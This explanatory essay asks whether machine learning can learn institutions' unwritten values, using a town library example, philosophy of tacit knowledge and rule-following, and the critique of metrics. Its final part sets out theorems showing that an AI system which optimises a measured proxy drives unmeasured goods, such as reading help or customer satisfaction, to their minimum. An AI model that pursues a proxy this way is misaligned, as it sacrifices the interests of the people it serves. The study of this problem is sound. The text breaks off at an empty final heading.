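# Can machine learning capture an institution's unwritten values and mission?

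## What an institution values and what its data record

Machine learning software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Courts, hospitals, libraries and public agencies use it to sort cases, rank applications and draft decisions. Their staff also follow values that they learned in training and on the job, and that documents and databases record only in part. Whether software can learn those values too is a question for philosophy and sociology as much as for computer science.

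Suppose a town library buys software to help plan its budget. The library's computer logs every loan, a counter at the door logs every visit, and each spring the head librarian uses the two totals to decide which books to buy and which services to keep. A monthly film evening brings in eighty people. On Tuesday afternoons, a librarian called Ruth sits with nine children who are struggling to read and who together borrow perhaps four books. The Tuesday session ranks last among the library's activities by loans and visits, but nobody on the staff would cut it. They also wouldn't turn away the man who spends most winter mornings by the radiator and has never held a library card, because they think a public library should be open to everyone.

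The library is an *institution*, meaning a lasting organisation or practice with shared roles and standards. Courts and professions such as nursing are also institutions. An institution's *mission* is what it exists to do, including the parts not written in any document. For example, the library's charter may well mention books and information but not Tuesday afternoons or the radiator.

Loans and visits are *metrics*, quantities that the library counts the same way every week. When the head librarian reads a high loan count as a sign that the library is serving the town, the count becomes a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what she wants. A proxy can be very different from what it stands for. In *The Limits of Data* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen recalls asking a researcher who was building AI to make "good art" how the team had defined good art for the machine. The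 team had used Netflix data on hours of engagement. Nguyen objected that gripping people is different from moving them. The researcher offered to use any large dataset that captured good art better, but Nguyen doubts that one will ever exist.

Suppose the library's software must predict which new books the town will want. Its makers train it on ten years of purchases, listing each title with the number of times people borrowed it. That number is the *label*, the recorded outcome or decision that a model (the program that training produces) learns to predict. The makers could have chosen another label, such as whether a librarian later kept the book or threw it out.

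If the makers want the software to act on the staff's wishes more broadly, they can write the goal down. A *specification*, the statement of a goal given to an AI system, can be a reward function (a formula that scores each result, here perhaps loans plus visits), a rule (never cancel a children's service without asking the children's librarian) or a text such as the charter. Or they can try *value learning*, which means inferring people's wishes from their behaviour, judgements or words instead of programming them in.

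### Why so much stays out of the record

Some information is missing from the library's database because nobody entered it. But Nguyen says much of the loss occurs because data has to make sense to strangers, so whoever collects it removes what only insiders would understand. For example, Nguyen gives each student essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. A dean can average the grade with thousands of others but can do almost nothing with the comments, which draw on months of conversation with one student.

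Land measurement went through the same change. The hide, an old unit, was the amount of land an average family needed to live on, so an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the river and what happened in a drought year. Large centralised bureaucracies preferred the acre, which an official could use without knowing any of that.

More is lost because people have *tacit knowledge*, which is what they know how to do or judge but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opened *Tacit Knowing* (1962) with the line "There are things that we know but cannot tell." For example, a cyclist can keep her balance with no idea, or quite the wrong idea, of how she does it.

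Polanyi explained it by a difference in attention. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts that she does not attend to. If she turned her whole attention to those acts, she could no longer ride. Recognition works the same way. A doctor relies on many slight signs to recognise a disease, and the symptoms listed in medical textbooks are useless to a student who has not practised at the bedside. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking.

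Polanyi's point also applies to teaching. A teacher can give examples and instructions, but the pupil still has to make the leap from the examples to the skill, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. Ruth may hear within a sentence or two that a child is guessing words from the pictures, but she might not know what gave it away.

The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, split Polanyi's idea into three kinds:

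- *Relational* tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or it has not occurred to anyone that you need telling. Collins had studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and much of what passed between them was of this sort.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community's life. Riding the same bicycle through traffic calls for it, because, as the economist Lynne Kiesling notes in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, drivers and cyclists follow unspoken conventions that change from place to place.

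Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. Collective knowledge they cannot, "as far as we can foresee", though he leaves room for some future genius to explain the social and prove him wrong. (Whether a machine could absorb it without anyone spelling it out is a matter of dispute among philosophers.)

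He also insists that the three are usually mixed. A machine could do most of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable depends on the standards of the people who bake and eat bread. Ruth's work is also mixed. She knows which child's parents have separated, has a reading-aloud voice that settles a restless group, and shares with her colleagues a sense of how much noise there should be in a children's corner.

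### Values beyond the task

Tacit knowledge is about how people know things. Two older ideas, one from sociology and one from moral philosophy, address why an organisation develops values that its output figures don't measure.

The sociologist Philip Selznick distinguished organisations from institutions in *Leadership in Administration* (1957), which devotes a chapter to how leaders define a mission. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) sets out his view. Seen purely as an organisation, a body is "an expendable tool" that its owners can redesign or scrap whenever something else would do the job better. It becomes an institution as people infuse it with value "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". Members come to treat its practices as worth keeping for their own sake, and outsiders come to expect it to stand for something.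 As a rough test, if the town could replace the library with a vending machine that lent just as many books and feel no loss, the library was a tool.

Selznick thought that the two sides exist together in nearly every formal organisation, and that routine administrative choices shape its values. His main case was the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that Congress set up in 1933 to develop a poor river basin in the American South. The TVA chose to run its farm programme through local agencies. That choice won it powerful allies and gave its electricity business time to grow, but it also led the TVA to defend a fairly prosperous group of farmers and oppose conservation policies that had been part of its original purpose.

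Alasdair MacIntyre's 1981 essay *The Nature of the Virtues* defines a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, in which people achieve certain goods by trying to meet those standards. He counts chess, farming and medicine as practices, but not planting turnips.

His example is a child who wants candy but doesn't want to play chess. An adult offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy for each weekly game, and the same amount again for a win. As long as the child plays only for candy, he or she has every reason to cheat if it will work. The adult hopes the child will eventually come to value what chess itself offers, a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. A child who plays for these can't gain them by cheating.

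Candy is a good *external* to chess, as money and prestige are for adults, because there is always some other way to get it. The analytical skill is *internal* because people can specify it only in terms of chess or similar games, with examples from them, and can recognise it only through the experience of playing. MacIntyre concludes that people without that experience cannot judge internal goods. This is a strong claim, and if it is right, such goods will be hard to identify from data.

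MacIntyre uses the word "institution" more narrowly than usual. For him, medicine is a practice and the hospital is the institution that sustains it. Institutions necessarily deal in external goods, such as the money they raise and the status they hand out. A practice cannot last long without an institution, but is always vulnerable to it. In the library, the budget and the visitor figures that justify it are external goods. The things Ruth would recognise as making a good Tuesday session are internal goods, and if the council asked her to explain them, she would probably tell a story about one child.

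### Three things the data can lack

Suppose the software recommends closing the Tuesday session, and Ruth objects. Their disagreement could have any of three causes.

The data may omit something staff know about the case, an *unrecorded fact*. For example, staff may know that the nearby primary school lost its reading teacher in January and that seven of the nine children go there. Such facts are part of what researchers call *hidden context*, information that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the training data. The remedy is to record more data. If the library adds fields for the child's school and the help available there, a model can take both into account.

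It is often hard to record what an institution values. Nguyen's university provides a blank box for notes beside each grade, but little of what professors write there reaches the people who look at averages. Categories also limit what data can record. The International Classification of Diseases has separate entries for falls from a chair, a wheelchair, a bed and a commode, but only two for falls in the natural world, one of which is for cliffs.

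Even with every relevant fact, down to each child's reading age, the software might still rank the session last, because nothing in the database shows how much one child's progress counts against eighty seats at a film. The software would then lack an *unrecorded value*, meaning a consideration, or the weight given to it, that guides decisions but appears in no metric or rule. If the weight leaves traces anywhere, they are in what the staff choose, what they refuse to give up and what they say when pressed, so the remedy is to learn better from those traces rather than collecting more facts about the children.

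The man by the radiator raises a different difficulty. This winter he has begun shouting at other visitors, and some parents have stopped bringing their children. One librarian thinks that being open to everyone means letting him stay. Another thinks the library is now shutting out the families. The library has never had to decide which of them is right, so it has a *value that it has not settled*, and better data or inference can't uncover an answer that doesn't exist. A model trained on the two librarians' past decisions would still produce a recommendation, which might blend their views or follow whichever librarian worked more shifts. Settling the question requires people with the authority to decide, such as the head librarian, the trustees or the council, to make a decision and answer for it.

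Unsettled values are normal in institutions. MacIntyre says that the goals of a practice are never fixed for all time, and that the practice's history changes them.

Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge concern how knowledge passes between people, so they match these absences only imperfectly. A fact nobody thought to mention is relational knowledge in his sense. The weight Ruth gives to a child's progress may be partly relational, if no one has asked her about it, and partly collective.

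### How a model comes into contact with values

Software can take in an institution's values by several routes, and what it takes in depends on the route.

In training on outcomes, the label is something that happened afterwards: the town borrowed the book, the patient recovered, the student graduated. Here the values enter when somebody chooses which outcome to count. Nguyen describes algorithms for predicting student success, a case that the philosophers Sina Fazelpour and David Danks had analysed. Administrators set the targets, and success came to mean things like graduation and drop-out rates. Students might have named their mental health or their friendships, but large datasets on those hardly exist. (What a system does when it then pursues such a target hard is a further problem.)

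A model trained on people's judgements uses their decisions as its labels. The library's software, for example, might learn from Ruth's choices about which books to keep. Her choices reflect facts missing from the database and values that nobody wrote down, but also her habits and her bad days, and the labels do not separate these influences. Analysts can also use such decisions to infer a *decision policy*, the weights that a decision-maker in effect gives to the features of a case. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) did this for judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and a set of German consumer credit decisions, by fitting a statistical formula to the past cases and reading off how much each feature counted.

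The newest route uses a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of writing, which can read the library's charter, minutes and complaints file and then give an opinion on the Tuesday session. It learns the library's values from whatever people wrote about them, and it also draws on what it learned about libraries in general during training. Weller and Barkett point out that organisations that hand decisions to such models implicitly assume they can transfer their own knowledge to the models, although much of that knowledge is tacit. Weller and Barkett also combined the routes in one of their tests, giving language models a written account of the weights they had estimated from past decisions.

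### Stating, learning and copying

Whether machine learning can capture an institution's unwritten values is really three questions: whether anyone can state those values, whether a system can learn them from examples, and whether it should copy them.

A rule can be precise and still differ from what the institution values. A legislature can set a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent, but it cares about impaired driving, and some people are impaired below the limit while others are unimpaired above it. Human students, at least, can sometimes learn what has not been fully stated, as Polanyi's medical students did when they learned at the bedside what no textbook could tell them.

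Whether a model should copy a pattern in past decisions is a separate question. The German credit decisions gave weight to applicants' sex and marital status and to whether they were foreign workers. Weller and Barkett warn that a model that matched those decisions perfectly might be faithfully reproducing discrimination. The town library's files could contain a similar pattern. Suppose that for thirty years it bought almost nothing in the language that a fifth of the town speaks at home. Staff could easily describe that pattern and a model could quickly learn it, but hardly any of the staff would want to continue it.

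## Can unwritten values be learned at all? The philosophical arguments

Suppose the library tries to write its values down for the software as a rule: keep any service that helps people who have nowhere else to go. The rule protects the Tuesday session, now that the nearby school has lost its reading teacher. Whether it protects the man by the radiator depends on what counts as help, and anyone who defines help will then have to explain how to apply the definition.

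### The rule regress

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein stated this problem in its general form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher orders a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the series correctly up to 1000 and continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. He took the order to mean adding 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000, and everything he wrote up to 1000 fits that reading as well as the teacher's.

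Wittgenstein's argument, which comes to a head in section 201 of the book, runs like this:

1. People can apply any stated rule to a new case in more than one way.
2. An interpretation that is supposed to settle the matter is one more statement, and people can apply that in more than one way too.
3. So if following a rule meant interpreting it, "no course of action could be determined by a rule".
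4. But people plainly do follow rules, and they can tell when somebody has broken one.
5. Therefore following a rule must rest on something other than interpretation.

Wittgenstein suggests that people learn how to apply a rule to new cases through training and custom. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises his answer as learning through examples, correction, habit and shared practices.

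*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) applies the argument against engineers who hope to fix an ambiguous instruction by making it more precise. A rule to promote the good of the majority might seem right in some cases, but someone could also read it as permission to take the organs of an innocent minority to find a cure for cancer. "Do not harm" is no safer, because new technologies keep creating kinds of harm that its writers did not foresee. In each case, choosing between readings requires a value judgement from outside the rule.

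Written rules still work for readers who already know roughly how to interpret them. Librarians apply "no food near the computers" every day without trouble because they have learned from one another what the rule is for. Software would have to get that knowledge elsewhere, most obviously from examples.

Saul Kripke extended the doubt to examples in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the book as the most widely discussed commentary on these passages. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defines an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum this person has done fits quus as well as plus, so nothing in their record shows that 68 + 57 should come to 125 instead of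 5.

Ruth's record has the same gap. Suppose in thirty years she has never agreed to close a children's service. Her decisions fit the rules "keep services for children", "keep services for children who are struggling" and "keep whatever Ruth runs", which give different answers only in cases that haven't come up yet.

If this ruled out learning by machines, it would also rule out learning by people. A trainee librarian sees only a limited number of Ruth's decisions, yet usually learns to continue them sensibly, because people share inclinations about what counts as going on in the same way and because others correct them. Every machine learning method is also biased towards some continuations over others. Testing a particular system on new cases can show whether its biases are close enough to the staff's inclinations.

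A related reply in *Machines of Meaning* (2024) is that behaviour comes first and rules are models of the consistencies people observe in it. Its example is an animal species whose young are born with a fixed set of calls but no instinct for when to use them. They use the calls wrongly at first and learn the right use by watching adults, without anyone ever stating a rule.

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein answers that public practice and communal agreement set the standard for following a rule correctly. If so, inspecting the software could not prove that it had learned the library's values. Other librarians would have to find that its decisions agree with theirs, and be available to correct any that don't.

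### Oakeshott's apprentice

The English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott came to a similar view from thinking about government. In his 1947 essay "Rationalism in Politics", he argued that every real activity involves two sorts of knowledge. People can put technical knowledge into rules, learn it from a book and apply it mechanically. Practical knowledge exists only in use. Falck's *Romanticism in Politics* quotes Oakeshott as saying that it "can neither be taught nor learned, but only imparted and acquired". People can acquire it only through apprenticeship to someone who constantly practises it, so someone who has only the book cannot carry on the activity properly.

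Oakeshott criticized a type he called the Rationalist, who, according to a summary in Partisan Review (1957), believes that whatever cannot be put into words is nothing. He thought such people were doing real damage. Education State's *Rationalism in Education* (2015) reprints a passage in which he complains that technical schools were replacing apprenticeship.

It is not entirely clear how much he was claiming. According to a comparison in VoegelinView, he says at some points that practical knowledge is a separate kind that has to come first, and at others that technical knowledge is parasitic on it and not much use. The first claim is weaker and more believable. A new librarian with a good procedures manual will surely do better in her first week than one without, even if the manual leaves out most of what Ruth knows.

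Oakeshott's account of apprenticeship also leaves open the possibility that machines could acquire practical knowledge, which he had no reason to consider. In his account, an apprentice acquires this knowledge through contact with the work, without anyone turning it into rules. A system trained on thousands of an expert's decisions has some contact with the work, but much less than an apprentice has. The apprentice sees the expert hesitate, asks her why, tries the next case alone and gets it wrong, while a database usually holds only the final decision.

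### Learning what nobody can state

In a 2014 paper, the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to a puzzle about automation. Programmers could hand a task to a computer only if somebody could spell out the steps, but people know more than they can tell. So computers took over bookkeeping long before they could do jobs that require judgement and common sense. Autor saw machine learning as a possible way around the paradox, since engineers could supply examples of right answers instead of rules. He found that some researchers expected more data and computing power to be enough to overcome it, while others suspected that machines would be right on average but miss the most informative exceptions.

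The optimists have been right about a great many tasks. The worry about exceptions still matters for institutions, because unwritten values often show up as exceptions. For example, keeping the Tuesday session is an exception by the library's own figures.

Mathematics helps explain why a neural network, the kind of program behind language models, can hold knowledge that nobody can state. Many such networks consist of units that either output zero (off) or pass on a weighted sum of their inputs (on). For any one pattern of units on and off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a person could write down as a rule. But 300 units allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most never occur, but the number that do can grow exponentially with the number of layers. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, conclude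 that a set of rules equivalent to the network exists, but not a reasonably small one. They think human intuition is hard to put into words for much the same reason.

Their example is machine translation. Google's older system, given a Japanese version of a Hemingway story, produced an English sentence about a leopard that ended "there is no that nobody explained". The neural system that replaced it wrote "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude". Both systems learned from data, so the improvement shows the value of a richer model more than the value of learning over rules. Translation systems also have millions of paired sentences to learn from, and many bilingual readers who can catch mistakes, while a library has a few hundred decisions, many of them made by one person. Researchers can test how much can be learned from so few decisions by measuring the *articulability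 gap*, which is how much better a model trained on judgements predicts them than a model limited to stated criteria.

Whether a network's success amounts to tacit knowledge depends on the definition. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. For Davies, someone tacitly knows a rule if a single inner cause explains all the responses that conform to it, rather than a separate cause for each. This definition concerns what happens inside one mind or machine, whereas Collins's collective tacit knowledge concerns a person's relation to a community. Collins could therefore still object even if Budding is right.

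### Collins on belonging

Collins has spent decades criticising artificial intelligence, and his argument against language models has these steps:

1. Some of what competent people know belongs to their group and changes as the group changes. Individuals acquire it through socialisation, which means growing into a community by taking part in its life.
2. Socialisation happens mostly through talk, in small groups whose members trust one another and control who joins.
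3. Language models learn mainly from written text, with no such group to sort it for them, and they are not present for the talk.
4. So they lack the collective knowledge of these groups, except where it has found its way into writing.

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, describes the family as the first such group. Parents always call the rattle a rattle, and he speculates that this is how a child first gets the idea of truth. The internet has no such consistency. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and is brought up only by the internet. The child would be conscious but would not form a stable picture of the world, so the objection doesn't depend on machines lacking consciousness.

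AI companies train their models further by having people rank answers and label unacceptable ones. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation and compares the programmers to surrogate parents. He says the wealthy founders of AI companies currently appear to choose what these parents teach.

Collins's best evidence comes from physics. In a 2014 study he sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. The paper's author was a physics professor, and one respondent remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further. Collins and Thorne (2026) revisit their reasons in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited each other, and this style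 of attack on relativity was long out of date. The citation pattern could perhaps be turned into an index, but it is hard to know where to set the cut-off. The physicists also knew that they risked missing "an unknown Einstein", and the field had seriously considered at least one wild claim because its author had earned respect.

Collins and Thorne concede that a model might happen to learn similar criteria from text alone, since mainstream and fringe journals are written differently. But they argue that physicists would not accept a statistical filter in place of their own sense of what is relevant, because it would mark down every new idea.

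This argument is about access, so better access might answer it, but a more capable model alone would not. Collins believes that talk can stand in for practice. As a sociologist, he spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and twice did well in tests that required him to pass as one of them. Software now transcribes meetings in many workplaces, and Collins and Thorne can imagine a model joining an expert group and learning from its conversation as he did. They think it would still lack, as Collins does, the general physics training that members bring. They also warn that if models took in speech from everywhere, nobody could maintain the boundaries that keep a group's standards steady. The argument is therefore strongest against a general-purpose model that reads the library's files from outside, and much weaker against a system that has had access to staff meetings for years.

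Unlike a colleague, even such a system would not be answerable to the group whose judgement it matched. A physicist who wrongly dismisses a good paper may face criticism from people whose respect she needs.

### Norms as learned patterns

Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a first version of their theory of appropriateness in 2024. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), the newer version, models human beings as if each had something like a large language model in the brain. In this model, people decide what to do by completing a pattern, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

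In their formal model, a person's current observations, relevant memories and thoughts make up a text *z*. The network assigns a probability *p*(*a* | *z*) to each possible continuation, and the person's next action is drawn from these probabilities. For example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. She will most likely eat the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably take the banana. If there were a plate instead of the banana, she would need no memory to know that she shouldn't eat the plate, because that knowledge is already in the network.

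Conventions are patterns that people repeat because of precedent. Alice is following one if editing her memories so that a growing share of the precedents pointed to a different action would make her steadily more likely to take that action. A behaviour is a norm when people who are mostly strangers share a convention of approval and disapproval that encourages it or discourages the alternative.

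The theory separates explicit norms from implicit ones. People can put explicit norms, such as laws, into words, and these norms have an effect only when people call them to mind. No single statement can capture an implicit norm, such as how close to stand in conversation. People learn implicit norms through examples, and repetition fixes them in the network's weights, the numbers that learning adjusts. If humans learn this way, then learning an unwritten norm requires no stated rule, and an artificial network could do it too.

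Much of the evidence that Leibo and colleagues give for their theory is indirect, such as studies in which language models predict activity in the brain's language areas. They accept that theories in which people maximise rewards can explain many of the same facts about norms, but claim that their own does so with fewer assumptions.

Applying this account to an institution raises two further difficulties. First, Leibo and colleagues assume that a model trained on enough of a culture's writing is a good stand-in for what its members share. This is more plausible for norms among strangers, such as keeping quiet in a library, than for the customs of one small staff, which on their account would have to come from Alice's particular memories. Second, they regard norms as largely arbitrary, like driving on the left or the right. But the staff would say that teaching struggling children to read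 matters, and that they would be wrong to stop even if every other library did. A system that had learned only what librarians do could express that thought only as another thing librarians tend to say.

### Records made for strangers

Nguyen's doubt is about the data. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that record-keepers remove whatever only insiders would understand. If he is right, and an institution's values show mainly in what they remove, a model cannot learn those values from the records.

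One of his examples is the US State Department's report on sex trafficking, which, according to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, measured a country's success by its conviction rate. Trafficking is closely tied to poverty. A country that reduced poverty would probably have less trafficking and fewer traffickers to convict, so it would seem to be failing on this measure.

The harm grows when people adopt the measure as their goal. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen says value capture occurs when a person or group has rich or half-formed values, their surroundings offer a simplified, explicit version of those values (typically a number), and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning. Using a proxy doesn't count as value capture if people keep checking whether it serves their values. For example, someone might aim for a daily step count for a few months, then drop the target if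 she doesn't feel any healthier.

Capture, or something close to it, occurred across American law schools. Nguyen relies on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, according to which schools once pursued different missions, such as legal research or serving a poor local community. Then *US News & World Report* began to rank them on a single scale. A school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and student interest, and most schools gave up their missions. Nguyen allows that some administrators may only have been responding to incentives. He sees clearer capture among applicants, many of whom stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and just aimed for the highest-ranked school.

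Value capture is a particular problem for machine learning because it changes the people a model learns from. If a head librarian has managed by loan counts for ten years, her decisions will put loans first, and a model trained on those decisions will learn to do the same. Nguyen also describes a less obvious form, in which people still describe their values in the old words but act on the metric. In that case, a model trained on the library's charter would learn a different mission from one trained on its budgets.

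The political scientist James Scott made a related argument about governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials can manage only what they can see, so they make the world *legible* by simplifying it into standard units that a distant office can record. In Scott's best-known case, German foresters began replacing mixed woodland in the late eighteenth century with even rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and at first yielded well. The second generation of trees did badly, partly because clearing the undergrowth and deadwood had impoverished the soil. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge of a particular place that such schemes push aside. His argument goes further than Nguyen's because the foresters turned their simplified record into a plan and changed the forest by following it.

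Both authors were writing mainly about standardised data, and language models weaken one part of their case. A dean may have no use for thousands of written comments on essays, but a language model can read ten thousand in an afternoon. It still won't have heard the conversations behind them, and a manager who asks it for a one-page summary will discard context again. Nguyen says that specialists can keep more detail in data they make for one another, because they share a background. This suggests that a model could learn a good deal from notes nurses write for other nurses, and less from the figures the hospital sends to its funders.

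### What numbers protect

Local judgement harms people too. The historian Theodore Porter showed in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), on which Nguyen draws heavily, that officials whom outsiders did not trust often turned to numbers. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed its cost-benefit analysis under pressure from Congress and from opponents of its projects. When anyone can repeat a calculation, an official has less room to favour a friend. Porter did not think this made the numbers neutral, and he called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

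Nguyen grants that public metrics are a powerful tool against bias and corruption, and one of his examples supports that point more strongly than he acknowledges. When Congress suspected nepotism in the National Endowment for the Arts, it made the agency account for its grants by ticket sales. Ticket sales are a bad measure of art, but when a panel of experts say that only they can recognise good work, outsiders cannot tell whether they are right or are funding their friends.

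Calling a judgement "tacit" can also hide prejudice. The physicists set the fringe paper aside partly because they had never heard of its author, and a less honest group could use that reason to exclude anyone from a university they looked down on. If MacIntyre is right that only practitioners can judge the goods of a practice, outsiders can't easily challenge practitioners' judgements. Nor can we assume a judgement is sound because it comes quickly and feels obvious. Leibo and colleagues hold that implicit norms change through repetition and not through reflection, so these norms are no more likely to shift towards sound arguments than unsound ones. For example, a lender that marked down foreign workers for thirty years might sincerely believe it was acting on experience.

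An institution can sometimes check an unwritten standard without writing it down. When orchestras hold auditions behind a screen, the judges still can't say exactly what makes a tone beautiful, but they can't favour a player for being a man. A claim to tacit expertise deserves more trust when the judgement passes this sort of test. But many institutional decisions, including Ruth's, depend on knowing the person, so an institution can't test them by hiding who the person is.

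### Stating, learning and standing

The rule regress and Oakeshott's argument are mainly about stating values. They give strong reason to think that no charter or specification, however long, will be enough without a reader who has the right training. They do not show that a machine cannot acquire that training. Kripke's version of the regress also applies to learning from examples, but it applies equally to human learners.

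Collins, Nguyen and Scott question whether a model will receive the information it needs to learn unwritten values. It may miss the conversations in which a group forms its standards, or the context that record-keepers leave out. This problem will be worse in some institutions than in others, and people can reduce it by giving the model better material. The theory of appropriateness makes success more plausible, at least for norms that are common across a society.

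Whether a model has the standing to apply the values is a separate question, which greater accuracy would not settle. If a community's agreement determines whether its values are being applied correctly, its members must be able to correct the model. Porter's history also draws attention to people outside the community who are affected by its decisions. They have reason to ask for grounds they can check, whether the judgement comes from Ruth or from a model that has learned to decide as she does.

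## What happens when a system optimises only the measured part of a mission

A manager who raised both loans and visits could fairly say she had done some good, but she would be using staff, money and space that the library also needs for things nobody counts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically what happens when a machine keeps increasing the counted part of what people want. The results hold even without bugs, bad data or ill will.

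### The missing-attribute model

Suppose somebody cares about L *attributes* of the world. In the library example, L is four, and the attributes are loans, visits, help with reading, and openness to people who have nowhere else to go. More of any attribute is always better if the others stay the same. *True utility* is the person's overall score for a state of the world, based on all L attributes.

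The machine optimises a *proxy utility* that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Here the proxy includes loans and visits, so J is two.

The attributes compete because resources are limited. Every state of the world requires some amount of resources, which goes up whenever any attribute goes up, and only states within the resource limit are possible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The machine changes the world bit by bit to raise the proxy as high as possible within these constraints.

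Theorem 1 states that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the machine has settled on a state where reading help is still above its floor.
2. Lowering reading help a little frees some resources and leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't mention it.
3. Spending those resources on loans raises the proxy.
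4. So a better state was available by the proxy's standard, and the machine could not have settled where it did.

In the proof, reading help disappears because it uses resources that could go to loans, regardless of how much anyone values it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) makes a similar point about language models. If the true reward is the training reward plus a missing component, a model can score perfectly on the training reward and still fall short on the true reward.

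The theorem is about a process that keeps optimising. Software that only ranks the library's activities isn't such a process, but the library as a whole is if the head librarian cuts the bottom-ranked activity every spring.

### The library in numbers

Each of the four goods gets a score of zero or more, and the budget limits the sum of the squared scores to 100. Because the scores are squared, each extra point uses more of the budget than the last. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, for example, while going from 7 to 8 uses 15. True utility is the sum of the four scores. The library's highest possible total is 20, which it reaches by scoring 5 on each good and using the whole budget.

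If the software maximises loans plus visits, it scores about 7.07 on each and zero on both reading help and openness. The annual report looks excellent because the measured total has risen from 10 to 14.1, but the true total has fallen from 20 to 14.1.

Whether the library ends up worse than it began depends on where it began. A badly run library with 3 on each good has a total of 12, and the same software would raise it to 14.1. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows that the final state must be worse than the starting one under a condition called Actual Balance. This condition holds when some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The library with 5 on each good meets the condition, unlike the badly run one, because its total is 20 and the other three goods can total at most 17.3 without any reading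 help. So staff who object to the software on these grounds are also claiming that the library is already fairly well balanced, and a reformer may reasonably ask them to defend that claim.

### How large the loss can be

In this example the floors limit the damage. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which there is no limit.

The first condition is *compactness*. For any level of true utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the budget, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Here that means the set includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it either exceeds the budget or becomes bad. The second condition is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor. Given both conditions, optimising the proxy eventually lowers true utility to any chosen level, however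 bad. Compactness is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some proxy.

The sum-of-squares constraint can't produce this kind of loss, because the square of a negative number is positive. Pushing reading help down to −5 would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the software would stop at zero even if the floor were lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nonetheless use the same constraint in their example, which they present as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2. The example is a content feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being.

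A system will keep lowering an unmeasured attribute without limit only if each reduction frees more resources for the measured ones. In Neth's example with two goods, *x* and *y*, the budget is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20 and the proxy includes only *x*. If *y* cannot fall below zero, the system ends with *x* at about 4.25. If the floor is −100 instead, the system lowers *y* to −100 to raise *x* to 4.32.

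Some things that institutions value can fall far below zero. People who once trusted a court may come to fear it. But the worst that can happen to the Tuesday session is that it ends. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any true utility with a lower limit, although proxies can plainly do harm even when there is one. For most institutions, Theorem 1 together with a condition like Actual Balance is therefore the better guide.

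### Naming every good, with the wrong weights

Adding reading help and openness to the proxy would help only if the weights were about right. Suppose the software counts all four goods but gives a point of loans a hundred times the weight of a point of any other good. Loans then end up at almost 10 and the other three goods at 0.1 each, for a true total of 10.3, which is lower than the total when two of the goods are left out altogether.

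In some states, no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy can value every attribute and still give its highest score to whichever of these states people like least. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and values both meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some proxies of this kind, it gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

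They also consider a proxy that scores almost every state nearly as people would. However strict the required agreement, some proxy meets it but gives its top score to the state that people think worst. This matters to anyone who plans to approve a system because it agreed with staff on 98 out of 100 cases. But Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, and they describe the one in their proof as not particularly natural. It is an open question how often training produces anything like it.

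### Goods that support each other

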